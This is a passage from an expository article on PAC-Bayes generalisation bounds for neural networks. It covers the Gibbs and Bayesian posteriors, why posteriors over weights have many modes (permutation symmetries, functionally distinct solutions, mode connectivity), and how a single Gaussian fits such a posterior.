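# Single-Gaussian approximations to the multimodal posterior over neural-network weights, and their cost in PAC-Bayes bounds

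## What do Bayesian inference and a PAC-Bayes bound each do with a distribution over weights?

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on how often a model that predicts with randomly drawn parameters will err on new data. It can be computed from the training data alone. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds with high probability and allows some error. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) traces the use of these bounds on neural networks back to 2002. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, meaning bounds on the error rate that were below 100%.

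Most of this work draws the network's weights from a single Gaussian, which has one peak, whereas the Bayesian posterior over those weights has a vast number of separate peaks. How much this mismatch weakens a bound depends on how the distribution is used, and Bayesian inference and PAC-Bayes theory use it differently.

### Weights, losses and three ways to predict

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction, such as a label. The prediction depends on the network's weights, a list $w$ of numbers that can run to millions or more. Ordinary training looks for one $w$ with a small training loss $\hat L(w)$, the average penalty over the $n$ training examples. With the 0–1 loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average is the error rate. With the negative log-likelihood, which for classifiers is the cross-entropy, the penalty is minus the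 logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The ultimate goal is a small $L(w)$, the expected loss on a new example from the same source.

Training can produce a probability distribution $Q$ over all possible $w$ instead of a single $w$. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways to predict with $Q$. The first is to draw a random $w$ from $Q$ for each prediction. The second is to always use the mean of $Q$ as the weights. The third is the model average, which averages the outputs of all the networks, each weighted by its probability under $Q$.

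### The Bayesian use: updating a belief

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $P$, a distribution with density $p(w)$ that describes which weights are plausible before any data come in. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels actually observed in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

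$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(w)\,p(D\mid w)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int p(w)\,p(D\mid w)\,dw .$$

The left-hand side is the Bayesian posterior. Weights that explain the labels well gain probability, and the rest lose it. To predict, a Bayesian takes the model average over this posterior.

The rescaling constant $Z$ is the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) describe it as the probability of generating the dataset with weights sampled from the prior. It is roughly the quality of the best fit multiplied by the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's. If only a small part of the prior fits the data, $Z$ is small even when the fit there is perfect. Their example compares a straight line through the origin, which has one coefficient, to a polynomial with a hundred. Both can reproduce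 data that lie on such a line, but random coefficients are far more likely to do so in the first model, so its $Z$ is larger.

For a neural network nobody can do the integral in $Z$ exactly, so practitioners approximate the posterior. That takes a way to measure how far one distribution is from another, and the usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right].$$

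Here $\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}$ means the average over draws from $Q$, and $q$ is the density of $Q$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, and is infinite if $Q$ puts probability somewhere that $P$ puts none. It is not symmetric: $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ generally differ. If $P$ spreads its probability evenly over a million options and $Q$ picks one of them, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, about 13.8 nats. For two Gaussians there is a closed formula. With $Q$ centred at $m$ with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ directions, and $P$ centred at zero with variance $\sigma^2$,

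$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac d2\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}-1\right].$$

So $Q$ moves away from $P$ in two ways, by shifting its centre and by narrowing (or widening) its spread.

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and looks for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. A common family is the mean-field Gaussian, a Gaussian in which every weight varies independently of the others. There is an obvious snag, since the divergence to the posterior contains the unknown $Z$. The way round it is to maximise another quantity, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

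$$\mathrm{ELBO}(Q)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

The two expressions agree because the joint probability of data and weights factors in two ways, as $p(w)\,p(D\mid w)$ and as $Z\,p(w\mid D)$. Sampling from $Q$ gives an estimate of the first expression without computing $Z$. In the second, $\log Z$ is the same for every $Q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence to the posterior by the same amount.

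### The PAC-Bayes use: limiting the error

If the prior or the likelihood describes the world badly, the posterior still follows correctly from Bayes' rule, but it is not guaranteed to predict well. A PAC-Bayes bound holds even if neither the prior $P$ nor the network describes the world accurately. It requires only that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed, unknown source, that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that $P$ does not depend on the data used to compute the bound.

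Write $\hat L(Q)$ and $L(Q)$ for the averages of $\hat L(w)$ and $L(w)$ over draws from $Q$. The kl bound, in the form used by Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, for all distributions $Q$ at once:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

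The lower-case kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$, and measures how far the true error is from the training error. On the right, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the complexity term. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, interprets it as the information gained in going from $P$ to $Q$, which normally comes from the sample. The term $\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ grows as we require more confidence, meaning a smaller $\delta$. Maurer reduced it from $\log(2n/\delta)$ for samples of eight or more, and it adds very little to the bound for a dataset of ordinary size.

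The proof is short, and it explains where the complexity term comes from:

1. For one fixed $w$, the training error is an average of $n$ independent numbers. Maurer shows that the expected value of $e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\|L(w))}$ over training samples is at most $2\sqrt n$.
2. Averaging over $w$ drawn from $P$ keeps that limit, because $P$ does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ is then at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples.
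3. For any function $f$ and every $Q$, $\mathbb E_Q[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb E_P[e^f]$. This "change of measure" carries the statement about $P$ over to $Q$, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the cost of the transfer.

A final use of convexity gives the bound. $Q$ enters only in the third step, after the probabilistic part of the argument is complete, so one can choose $Q$ after seeing the data.

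To get a percentage, one inverts the kl by finding the largest true error that satisfies the inequality, given the training error and the right-hand side. In a made-up case, there are 50,000 training examples, the training error averaged over draws from $Q$ is 5%, the complexity term is 5,000 nats and $\delta=0.05$. The confidence term adds only 9 nats, so the right-hand side is 5,009/50,000, or about 0.100. A true error of 15% gives a kl of 0.051, which satisfies the inequality, but 21% gives 0.103, which is slightly too large. The largest true error that satisfies the inequality is about 20.7%, which is the risk certificate.

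$\hat L(Q)$ is an average over infinitely many networks, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimate it from a finite number of random draws. They then apply a second inversion of the same kind to cover the sampling error. This second step adds a little to the bound's failure probability.

The kl form is tight but awkward to minimise. Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, derived a looser and more convenient version from it. They replace the kl by a simpler lower limit, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge(b-a)^2/(2b)$ for $a<b$. This leaves a square root of a product, which they split into a sum with $\sqrt{xy}\le\frac12(\lambda x+y/\lambda)$. Rearranging gives the λ bound:

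$$L(Q)\le\frac{\hat L(Q)}{1-\frac\lambda2}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n\lambda\left(1-\frac\lambda2\right)}.$$

This bound holds for all $Q$ and all $\lambda$ between 0 and 2 simultaneously, so one can also tune $\lambda$ on the data. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fitting the training data relative to staying near the prior. In the made-up case above, $\lambda=1$ gives 30.0% and the best choice, $\lambda\approx0.83$, gives 29.2%, while the kl form gives 20.7%. Because relaxing the bound makes it looser, practitioners often train with a relaxed bound and then compute the final certificate with the kl form.

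### The best distribution, and the cost of any other

For a fixed $\lambda$, which $Q$ makes the λ bound smallest? Only two terms depend on $Q$, and over the common denominator $n\lambda(1-\lambda/2)$ they add up to $n\lambda\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior $Q^*$, which reweights the prior by an exponential of the training loss:

$$q^*(w)=\frac{p(w)\,e^{-n\lambda\hat L(w)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\!\left[e^{-n\lambda\hat L(w)}\right].$$

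The letter $Z$ returns because this average does the job of the marginal likelihood, with $e^{-n\lambda\hat L(w)}$ in place of the likelihood. The proof that $Q^*$ is best takes two lines. Dividing the density of any $Q$ by that of $Q^*$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{q(w)}{q^*(w)}=\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}+n\lambda\hat L(w)+\log Z .$$

Averaging both sides over draws from $Q$ turns the two ratios into KL divergences, and moving $\log Z$ across gives

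$$n\lambda\,\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}[\hat L(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=-\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*).$$

The left side is the part of the bound that depends on $Q$. On the right, $-\log Z$ is the same for every $Q$, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)$ is zero at $Q=Q^*$ and positive everywhere else. So $Q^*$ is the unique minimiser, and any other distribution loosens the λ bound by exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)}{n\lambda\left(1-\frac\lambda2\right)} .$$

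With 50,000 examples and $\lambda=1$ the denominator is 25,000, so every 250 nats between $Q$ and $Q^*$ add one percentage point to the certificate.

We can check all this by hand with a toy case that Thiemann and colleagues use for another purpose. It has two hypotheses, each with prior probability ½, and their training losses are 0 and 0.5, with $n=100$ and $\delta=0.01$. At $\lambda=1$, the Gibbs posterior puts almost all its probability on the first hypothesis, $-\log Z$ is $\log2\approx0.69$, and the bound is 16.6%. If $Q$ is the prior instead, the complexity term drops to zero, but the average training loss is 0.25 and the bound rises to 65.2%. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)$ is then 24.3 nats, and dividing it by 50 gives the difference between the two bounds, 48.6 percentage points.

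The identity splits the $Q$-dependent part of a bound into a term that a better $Q$ can remove and a term, $-\log Z$, that doesn't depend on $Q$. Only changing the prior, $\lambda$, the network or the data will change the second term. It need not grow in proportion to the number of weights. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, analyse how it scales. In a regular model, where the data eventually determine every parameter, $-\log Z$ exceeds the loss term at the best fit by about $\frac d2\log n$ for $d$ parameters. In an overparameterised model, the coefficient of $\log n$ can be much smaller than $d/2$, because directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss add nothing to it.

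The formula compares two distributions at the same $\lambda$, and it holds only if $Q^*$ and the bound use the same loss. In practice the two losses often differ. For example, Ujváry and colleagues sample from a Gibbs posterior built on a bounded version of the cross-entropy, then certify the 0–1 error. The kl form of the bound has no equally simple expression, but it still increases with both $\hat L(Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, so its best $Q$ is again a Gibbs posterior for some value of $\lambda$.

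### When the two distributions coincide

The Gibbs posterior has the form of Bayes' rule, with an exponentiated loss in place of the likelihood. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, then $n\hat L(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)$, and $e^{-n\hat L(w)}$ is the likelihood. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) used this in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* to show that, with that loss and the matching trade-off parameter, the $Q$ that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound is the Bayesian posterior. The minimum of the training-loss-plus-KL objective is then $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the marginal likelihood, so among several models the one with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest bound. They illustrate this by fitting polynomials of degree one to seven to fifteen noisy points from a sine curve. The complexity term keeps rising with the degree, while the training loss falls sharply from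 degree two to three and barely changes afterwards, so the sum is lowest at degree three.

The match has conditions. Standard PAC-Bayes bounds need a bounded loss, and the negative log-likelihood has no upper limit: a network that gives the correct label a probability near zero incurs an enormous penalty. Germain and colleagues first exclude such weights through the prior, so that the loss stays in a range $[a,b]$, and later prove a bound for certain unbounded losses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss under the posterior is then at most

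$$\frac{s^2}{2(1-c)}-\frac1n\log(Z\delta),$$

where $s$ and $c$ describe how heavily the loss can vary. The first term does not shrink as $n$ grows, so this bound never closes in on the true loss, however much data there is.

The λ bound also requires a loss between 0 and 1, so a loss with range $[a,b]$ must be divided by $b-a$. The Gibbs posterior then equals the Bayesian one only at $\lambda=b-a$. Since $\lambda$ must be below 2, the bound's minimiser $Q^*$ cannot be the exact Bayesian posterior when $b-a$ is 2 or more. It is instead a fractional or tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power below one. If the loss is the 0–1 error, $Q^*$ is not a Bayesian posterior over a classifier's weights in the usual sense.

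Lotfi and colleagues accept the formal link with the marginal likelihood $Z$ but deny that it makes $Z$ a good guide to which trained model will predict best. A very diffuse prior gives a small $Z$, because most of its weights fit the data badly, yet the posterior may concentrate on excellent solutions after a few examples. They also find cases with neural networks where a higher $Z$ goes with worse generalisation. By the same reasoning, the bound can give a poor certificate, even at $Q^*$, for a network that predicts well.

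### Loose but valid, and about single draws

Approximation error has different consequences in the two frameworks. A Bayesian who replaces the posterior with a crude Gaussian gets different predictions and uncertainty estimates, with no guarantee that they are close to the correct ones. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the crude Gaussian is another choice of $Q$, and because the theorem covers every $Q$ simultaneously, a poor choice loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. The computed bound can be invalid if an assumption is violated, for example by tuning the prior on the same data that enter the bound, or if $\hat L(Q)$ or $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is underestimated. Underestimating the KL is unlikely when $Q$ and the prior are both Gaussian, because the KL then has a closed form, but it is a real risk for distributions whose KL has to be estimated.

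A PAC-Bayes bound limits $L(Q)$, the average error of networks drawn one at a time from $Q$. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (2015) points out that PAC-Bayes analyses concern this randomised predictor, not the model average that a Bayesian would use. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report test errors for the random draw, the model average and a single fixed network, but their certificates apply only to the random draw. Bounding the error of even a single fixed network taken from $Q$ requires an extra argument, which *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) calls a derandomization bound.

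The two errors can differ greatly. Suppose $Q$ gives equal probability to three classifiers, each wrong on a different third of the inputs. A random draw errs a third of the time, but a majority vote never errs, because two of the three are right on every input. The vote can also do worse than the average draw, but its error is at most twice $L(Q)$, because it fails on an input only if at least half of the probability in $Q$ sits on classifiers that fail there. *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) uses this factor of two to turn a bound on single draws into one on the vote. Germain and colleagues note that the vote's error sometimes reaches this limit, and that the vote can also be perfect when single draws do barely better than a coin flip.

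For convex losses, the model average has a loss no higher than the average loss of a single network drawn from $Q$. With the squared loss, the difference equals the variance of the networks' predictions, averaged over inputs, so it is larger when the networks disagree more. Neither $\hat L(Q)$ nor $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures that disagreement. The bound is the same whether two networks fail on different inputs or on the same ones, provided that their training losses and their probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ are the same in both cases.

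## Why does the posterior over a network's weights have many modes?

A mode is a local peak of the posterior density, and a network's posterior has many modes for two reasons. First, reordering the hidden units gives a different weight vector that computes the same function, so every good solution has a huge number of symmetric copies. Second, some solutions fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on new inputs. The region around any one peak is also often thin and curved, so no Gaussian matches it well. The Gibbs posterior of PAC-Bayes theory has the same structure, because the training loss, like the likelihood, depends on the weights only through the function they compute.

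### Symmetric copies

The smallest network with this kind of symmetry has one input, two hidden units and two trainable weights:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0).$$

*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that sums two ReLU units and is trained on data from the function $\alpha|x|$. The weights $(\alpha,-\alpha)$ fit perfectly, with one unit handling positive inputs and the other negative ones. Swapping the units doesn't change their sum, so $(-\alpha,\alpha)$ fits equally well. The posterior therefore has two peaks, mirror images of each other. The point halfway between them, $(0,0)$, is a network that outputs zero for every input.

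The same thing happens in any hidden layer. Take $f(x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)$, where $\phi$ acts on each unit separately, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$. Since $\phi(Pz)=P\phi(z)$ and $P^\top P$ is the identity,

$$W_2P^\top\phi(PW_1x+Pb_1)=W_2P^\top P\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1).$$

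Whether the posterior has the same symmetry depends on the prior. Write $\pi w$ for the reordered weights. The likelihood satisfies $p(D\mid\pi w)=p(D\mid w)$, because both weight vectors compute the same function. A Gaussian prior centred at zero, with one variance for all weights, depends only on the length of $w$, which reordering preserves. Hence

$$p(\pi w\mid D)=\frac{p(\pi w)\,p(D\mid\pi w)}{Z}=\frac{p(w)\,p(D\mid w)}{Z}=p(w\mid D),$$

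and every peak has copies of exactly the same height and shape. A prior that treats the units differently breaks this equality. A Gaussian centred on one particular vector of random starting weights, for example, favours some orderings over others.

A layer of $h$ units has $h!$ orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply, so a peak can have up to $h_1!\,h_2!\cdots$ copies. There are fewer copies if two units have identical weights, since swapping them changes nothing. For a single layer of 600 units, $600!$ is about $10^{1408}$, and its natural logarithm is about 3,242 nats. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the count at $10^{3498}$ for a plain network with three layers of 512 units and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

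Some activation functions add more copies. Tanh is odd, meaning $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, so flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit can flip independently, which multiplies the count by $2^h$. For 600 units, this adds 416 nats to the log of the count. The factorial is the larger factor for any layer of reasonable width.

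ReLU units have a continuous symmetry. For any $c>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. The equivalent weight vectors form a curve, so they cannot be counted. A Gaussian prior breaks this symmetry because it penalises the sum of squared weights. If the incoming weights have length $A$ and the outgoing weights have length $B$, the sum after rescaling is $c^2A^2+B^2/c^2$, which is smallest when the rescaled lengths are equal. For example, a unit with lengths 4 and 1 has a sum of 17, while the balanced version, with lengths 2 and 2, has a sum of 8. Along the curve, the posterior density therefore peaks at the balanced point.

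Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) prove in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that a whole ReLU network has exactly one best rescaling. But the small networks they trained never reached it, even with weight decay, the penalty that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. So it is a simplification to assume that the prior has removed this symmetry from trained networks.

Some of the copies are close together. Gelberg and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the distance from a weight vector to its nearest copy, relative to the vector's length, shrinks towards zero as the layer gets wider. A wide enough layer is bound to contain two similar units, and swapping them hardly changes the weight vector, whereas a random reordering moves nearly every unit.

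### Functionally distinct solutions

If symmetry were the only source of the modes, any two training runs would end at copies of one network and agree on every input. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested this by training three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from different random starting weights. For each pair of trained networks, they computed the angle between the weight vectors and the fraction of images on which the predicted labels differed.

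The weight vectors from different starts were nearly orthogonal. This is weak evidence that the networks compute different functions, since reordering the units of one network can also produce a vector far from the original. Their predictions are stronger evidence, because symmetric copies always make identical predictions, while these networks disagreed much more than successive snapshots from a single training run did. Fort and colleagues also sampled weights around one trained solution in several ways, including from a Gaussian with diagonal covariance. They compared predicted probabilities on images of house numbers, which the networks had never seen in training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.384 between independent runs, 0.153 within one run and 0.034 between draws from the diagonal Gaussian.

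Four years later, Laurent and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, training 1,000 copies of the ResNet-18 architecture independently on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. The disagreement varied very little from pair to pair, so near-duplicates were extremely rare. They also measured the distance from several approximations to this collection of networks, before and after removing the symmetries. Before removal, the distance was 5.7 for a Gaussian around one solution and 0.6 for ten Gaussians around independent solutions. After removal, the distances were 7.0 and 4.3, so using several solutions still helped, but less. Their reference distribution consists of trained networks, not exact posterior samples, so a plain ensemble of independently trained networks scores zero almost by construction.

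The variety of functions in the true posterior depends on the amount of data. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses one-hidden-layer ReLU networks when a network of exactly the same size generated the data. As the dataset grows without limit, the posterior shrinks to equally tall spikes at the orderings of one weight vector, all of which compute the same function. Deep networks have far more weights than this idealised case requires, and on image datasets of ordinary size, separate training runs produce clearly different functions.

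Even so, capturing the variety of functions in the posterior may take far fewer samples than there are modes. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, ran many sampling chains, each from its own starting point, and averaged their predictions. On a small regression dataset and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the predictive score stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains.

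### The shape of a single mode

A Gaussian is a natural approximation to the posterior near a smooth, isolated peak. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, after scaling by the number of examples. This fails when the Hessian is degenerate, meaning the loss has no curvature in some directions.

The problem appears even in a network with two weights, $f(x)=w_1w_2x$. If the data come from $y=x$, the loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ up to a constant, which is zero along the whole curve $w_2=1/w_1$. At the point $(1,1)$ the Hessian has eigenvalue 4 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 0 in the direction $(1,-1)$. Moving in the flat direction to $(1+t,1-t)$ gives a loss of $t^4$, which is negligible for small $t$ but reaches 1 at $(2,0)$, because the valley has curved away and passes through $(2,\tfrac12)$ instead. A Gaussian centered at $(1,1)$ misses most of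 the valley if it is narrow in the flat direction, and puts probability on networks with high loss if it is wide. The valley stays curved even with a prior that makes the peak at $(1,1)$ well defined.

If the best slope is zero instead of one, the loss is $(w_1w_2)^2$. Its minima are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, where the Hessian is zero in every direction. An unnecessary hidden unit produces the same kind of crossing, because either its incoming or its outgoing weight can move freely as long as the other stays at zero.

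Surplus units also create valleys that stay completely flat under a Gaussian prior. Suppose one unit with incoming and outgoing weights $\omega^*$ is enough, but the network has two. Rügamer, using results from Kobialka and colleagues, gives them the weights $\sqrt c\,\omega^*$ and $\sqrt{1-c}\,\omega^*$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Because a ReLU unit's contribution is the product of its outgoing weight and an activation proportional to its incoming weights, the two units contribute shares $c$ and $1-c$ of the original. Neither the function nor the sum of squared weights depends on $c$. These solutions form a quarter circle, and more data narrows the posterior around this arc but does not shorten it, so the classical theorem that a posterior approaches a Gaussian of width proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ does not apply.

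These arcs can link the symmetric copies together. In a network with three units, of which the data require two, there are $3!=6$ ways to assign the two useful roles and the idle one. The idle unit can gradually take over the role of either other unit, which then becomes idle. Repeated moves of this kind can pass through all six arrangements along a closed loop of six arcs without changing the function or the prior density. In this setting, one surplus unit is enough to merge the isolated peaks into one connected set.

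However, probability is spread unevenly along the loop. Rügamer finds that the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that sum to one, with parameter $(p+1)/2$ for $p$ inputs. For $p=5$, the size used in the experiments, the chance that either of two units has a share below 5% is about 0.2%. With 784 inputs, the same formula would keep the split within a few percentage points of even. So although the arcs connect at the corners, the posterior has almost no probability near them.

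Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods sample the posterior through a long series of small moves. Rügamer shows that if the update rule treats all units alike and changes smoothly with the weights, a chain will almost surely stay within one ordering of the units. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a widely used MCMC method, falls outside the theorem because it draws random momentum, but in the experiments it also switched orderings less than once per chain on average. Staying in one ordering does not affect predictions, since the other orderings compute the same functions, but missing solutions that compute different functions is a bigger concern.

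Plotting each weight separately can fail to show what a wide network has learned. Kobialka and colleagues analyse a linear network with $M$ hidden units, $f(x)=\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x$, which has learned the slope $\beta$. For large $M$, every weight has mean zero and nearly the same variance as under the prior, and the covariance between a unit's two weights is only $\beta/M$. The $M$ covariances add up to $\beta$, which is the entire learned function. Independent weights with the same means and variances would have an average slope of zero.

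Their sampling experiments on deeper ReLU networks, with up to ten million posterior samples, gave similar results. Individual weights in the middle layers have smooth, prior-like distributions, while those in the first and last layers often have several peaks or sharp concentrations. The correlations between weights remain intricate in large networks. So a bell-shaped histogram for each weight is no evidence that the joint distribution is close to a Gaussian, let alone a mean-field one.

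### Are the peaks really isolated?

The loop of arcs is an exact result for a simple architecture. In large networks, the evidence that solutions are connected comes mostly from experiments. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues found that a curved path of almost constant low loss joins two trained networks, even though the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. This property is called mode connectivity. Fort and colleagues built such a path for a CIFAR-10 network and found that accuracy stayed roughly constant along it while the predicted labels changed, so the path linked functionally distinct solutions.

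A low-loss path is also weaker evidence about the posterior than it appears. The likelihood is $e^{-n\hat L(w)}$, so with 50,000 examples, a rise of 0.01 in the average cross-entropy divides the likelihood by $e^{500}$. That rise would be barely visible on an ordinary loss plot, but it creates a very deep trough in the posterior.

A more demanding test is whether the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks. For networks of similar loss, the loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its ends. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, the barrier disappears once the units of one network are suitably reordered. If they are right, the posterior's many modes are mainly reordered copies of one broad region of low loss.

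Ainsworth and colleagues found practical ways to search for the reordering. The fastest permutes the units of network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of network A. Solving this exactly for several layers at once is NP-hard, because reordering a layer's units affects the weights both into and out of that layer. They instead improve the ordering of one layer at a time, which is an easy matching problem, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and doesn't use the training data.

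After alignment, the barrier vanished for plain networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and for sufficiently wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. Networks of standard width kept a barrier. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%. These failures are hard to interpret because the search may have missed a good permutation among the very many possible ones. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation can connect linearly. This does not contradict the conjecture, which concerns only solutions that gradient descent tends to find, but it does mean that the single basin cannot be a property of the architecture alone.

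*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves, for the simple case of linear networks with invertible weight matrices, that the minima fall into disconnected pieces. This is because a matrix with positive determinant cannot change continuously into one with negative determinant while staying invertible. Swapping two hidden units flips the sign of the determinant, so all the minima are connected up to permutation.

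*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak and a strong form of the claim that networks can be linearly connected after permutation. In the weak form, the permutation may be different for each pair of networks. The strong form requires a single permutation of each network that works with all the others. Results for pairs support only the weak form, so they do not show that all solutions can be permuted into one basin.

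Alignment does not change a network's predictions. If A and B disagree on 20% of inputs, then A and the reordered B disagree on the same 20%. A single low-loss basin can therefore contain many functionally distinct solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained two networks on different, biased parts of CIFAR-100. Averaging the aligned weights gave a network with a lower test loss than either original, but averaging the two networks' outputs worked better still. Training on different data will have made these two networks differ more than usual.

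Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, extended the idea to distributions. They fitted mean-field Gaussians by variational inference from two random starts, then interpolated between their means and standard deviations, scoring the model average at each step. Mixing the two Gaussians in changing proportions would show no barrier, but only because a mixture never samples the weights in between. Without alignment, the predictions were much worse midway. After they permuted the units to match means and standard deviations, the barrier was zero for plain networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nearly zero for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. The experiment compares two Gaussian approximations, each fitted around its own solution, so it provides little direct evidence about the exact posterior between them.

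Widening the networks can remove part of the barrier without any alignment. Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks become linearly connected even unaligned, provided their output confidence is recalibrated. Building on this finding, Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, fitted mean-field Gaussians to ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the standard width and followed the unaligned path between pairs of them. As the width grew, the barrier shrank for the single network at the mean of the Gaussian but stayed large for the model average.

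They trace the difference to the strength of the signal inside the network. At the midpoint, each layer's weight matrix is the average of two matrices that respond to nearly unrelated patterns. Each matrix responds to only about half of the incoming signal's energy, and averaging two unrelated outputs halves the energy again. Relative to its input, each layer's output signal therefore has about a quarter of its usual energy, while the random noise in the weights is as strong as before. The network at the mean has no such noise and still works, but in networks sampled around it, the noise overwhelms the signal. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint returned the ratio of noise to signal to normal and, at the largest width, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Good networks exist between the two solutions, but they occupy a narrower region than the Gaussians at either end.

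## What does a single Gaussian do when it is fitted to such a posterior?

Variational inference usually leaves a single Gaussian on one mode of the posterior. Ignoring the other modes increases the KL divergence fairly little, by $\log K$ nats when there are $K$ equal, well-separated modes. Most of the harm that researchers have traced in detail comes from restricting the Gaussian to a diagonal covariance, which would be harmful even if the posterior had only one mode.

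### Between two peaks or on one of them

The simplest target with two modes is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, a distance $\Delta$ apart:

$$T=\tfrac12\,N(0,1)+\tfrac12\,N(\Delta,1).$$

The Gaussian $Q$ that best fits the target $T$ depends on the direction of the KL divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(T\|Q)$ averages $\log(t/q)$ over draws from the target. Half of those draws come from each peak, so the divergence is large if $Q$ gives either peak little probability. The minimiser has the same mean and variance as the target, $\Delta/2$ and $1+\Delta^2/4$. At $\Delta=10$ it is centred at 5, where the target has almost no probability, and it covers both peaks with a standard deviation of 5.1.

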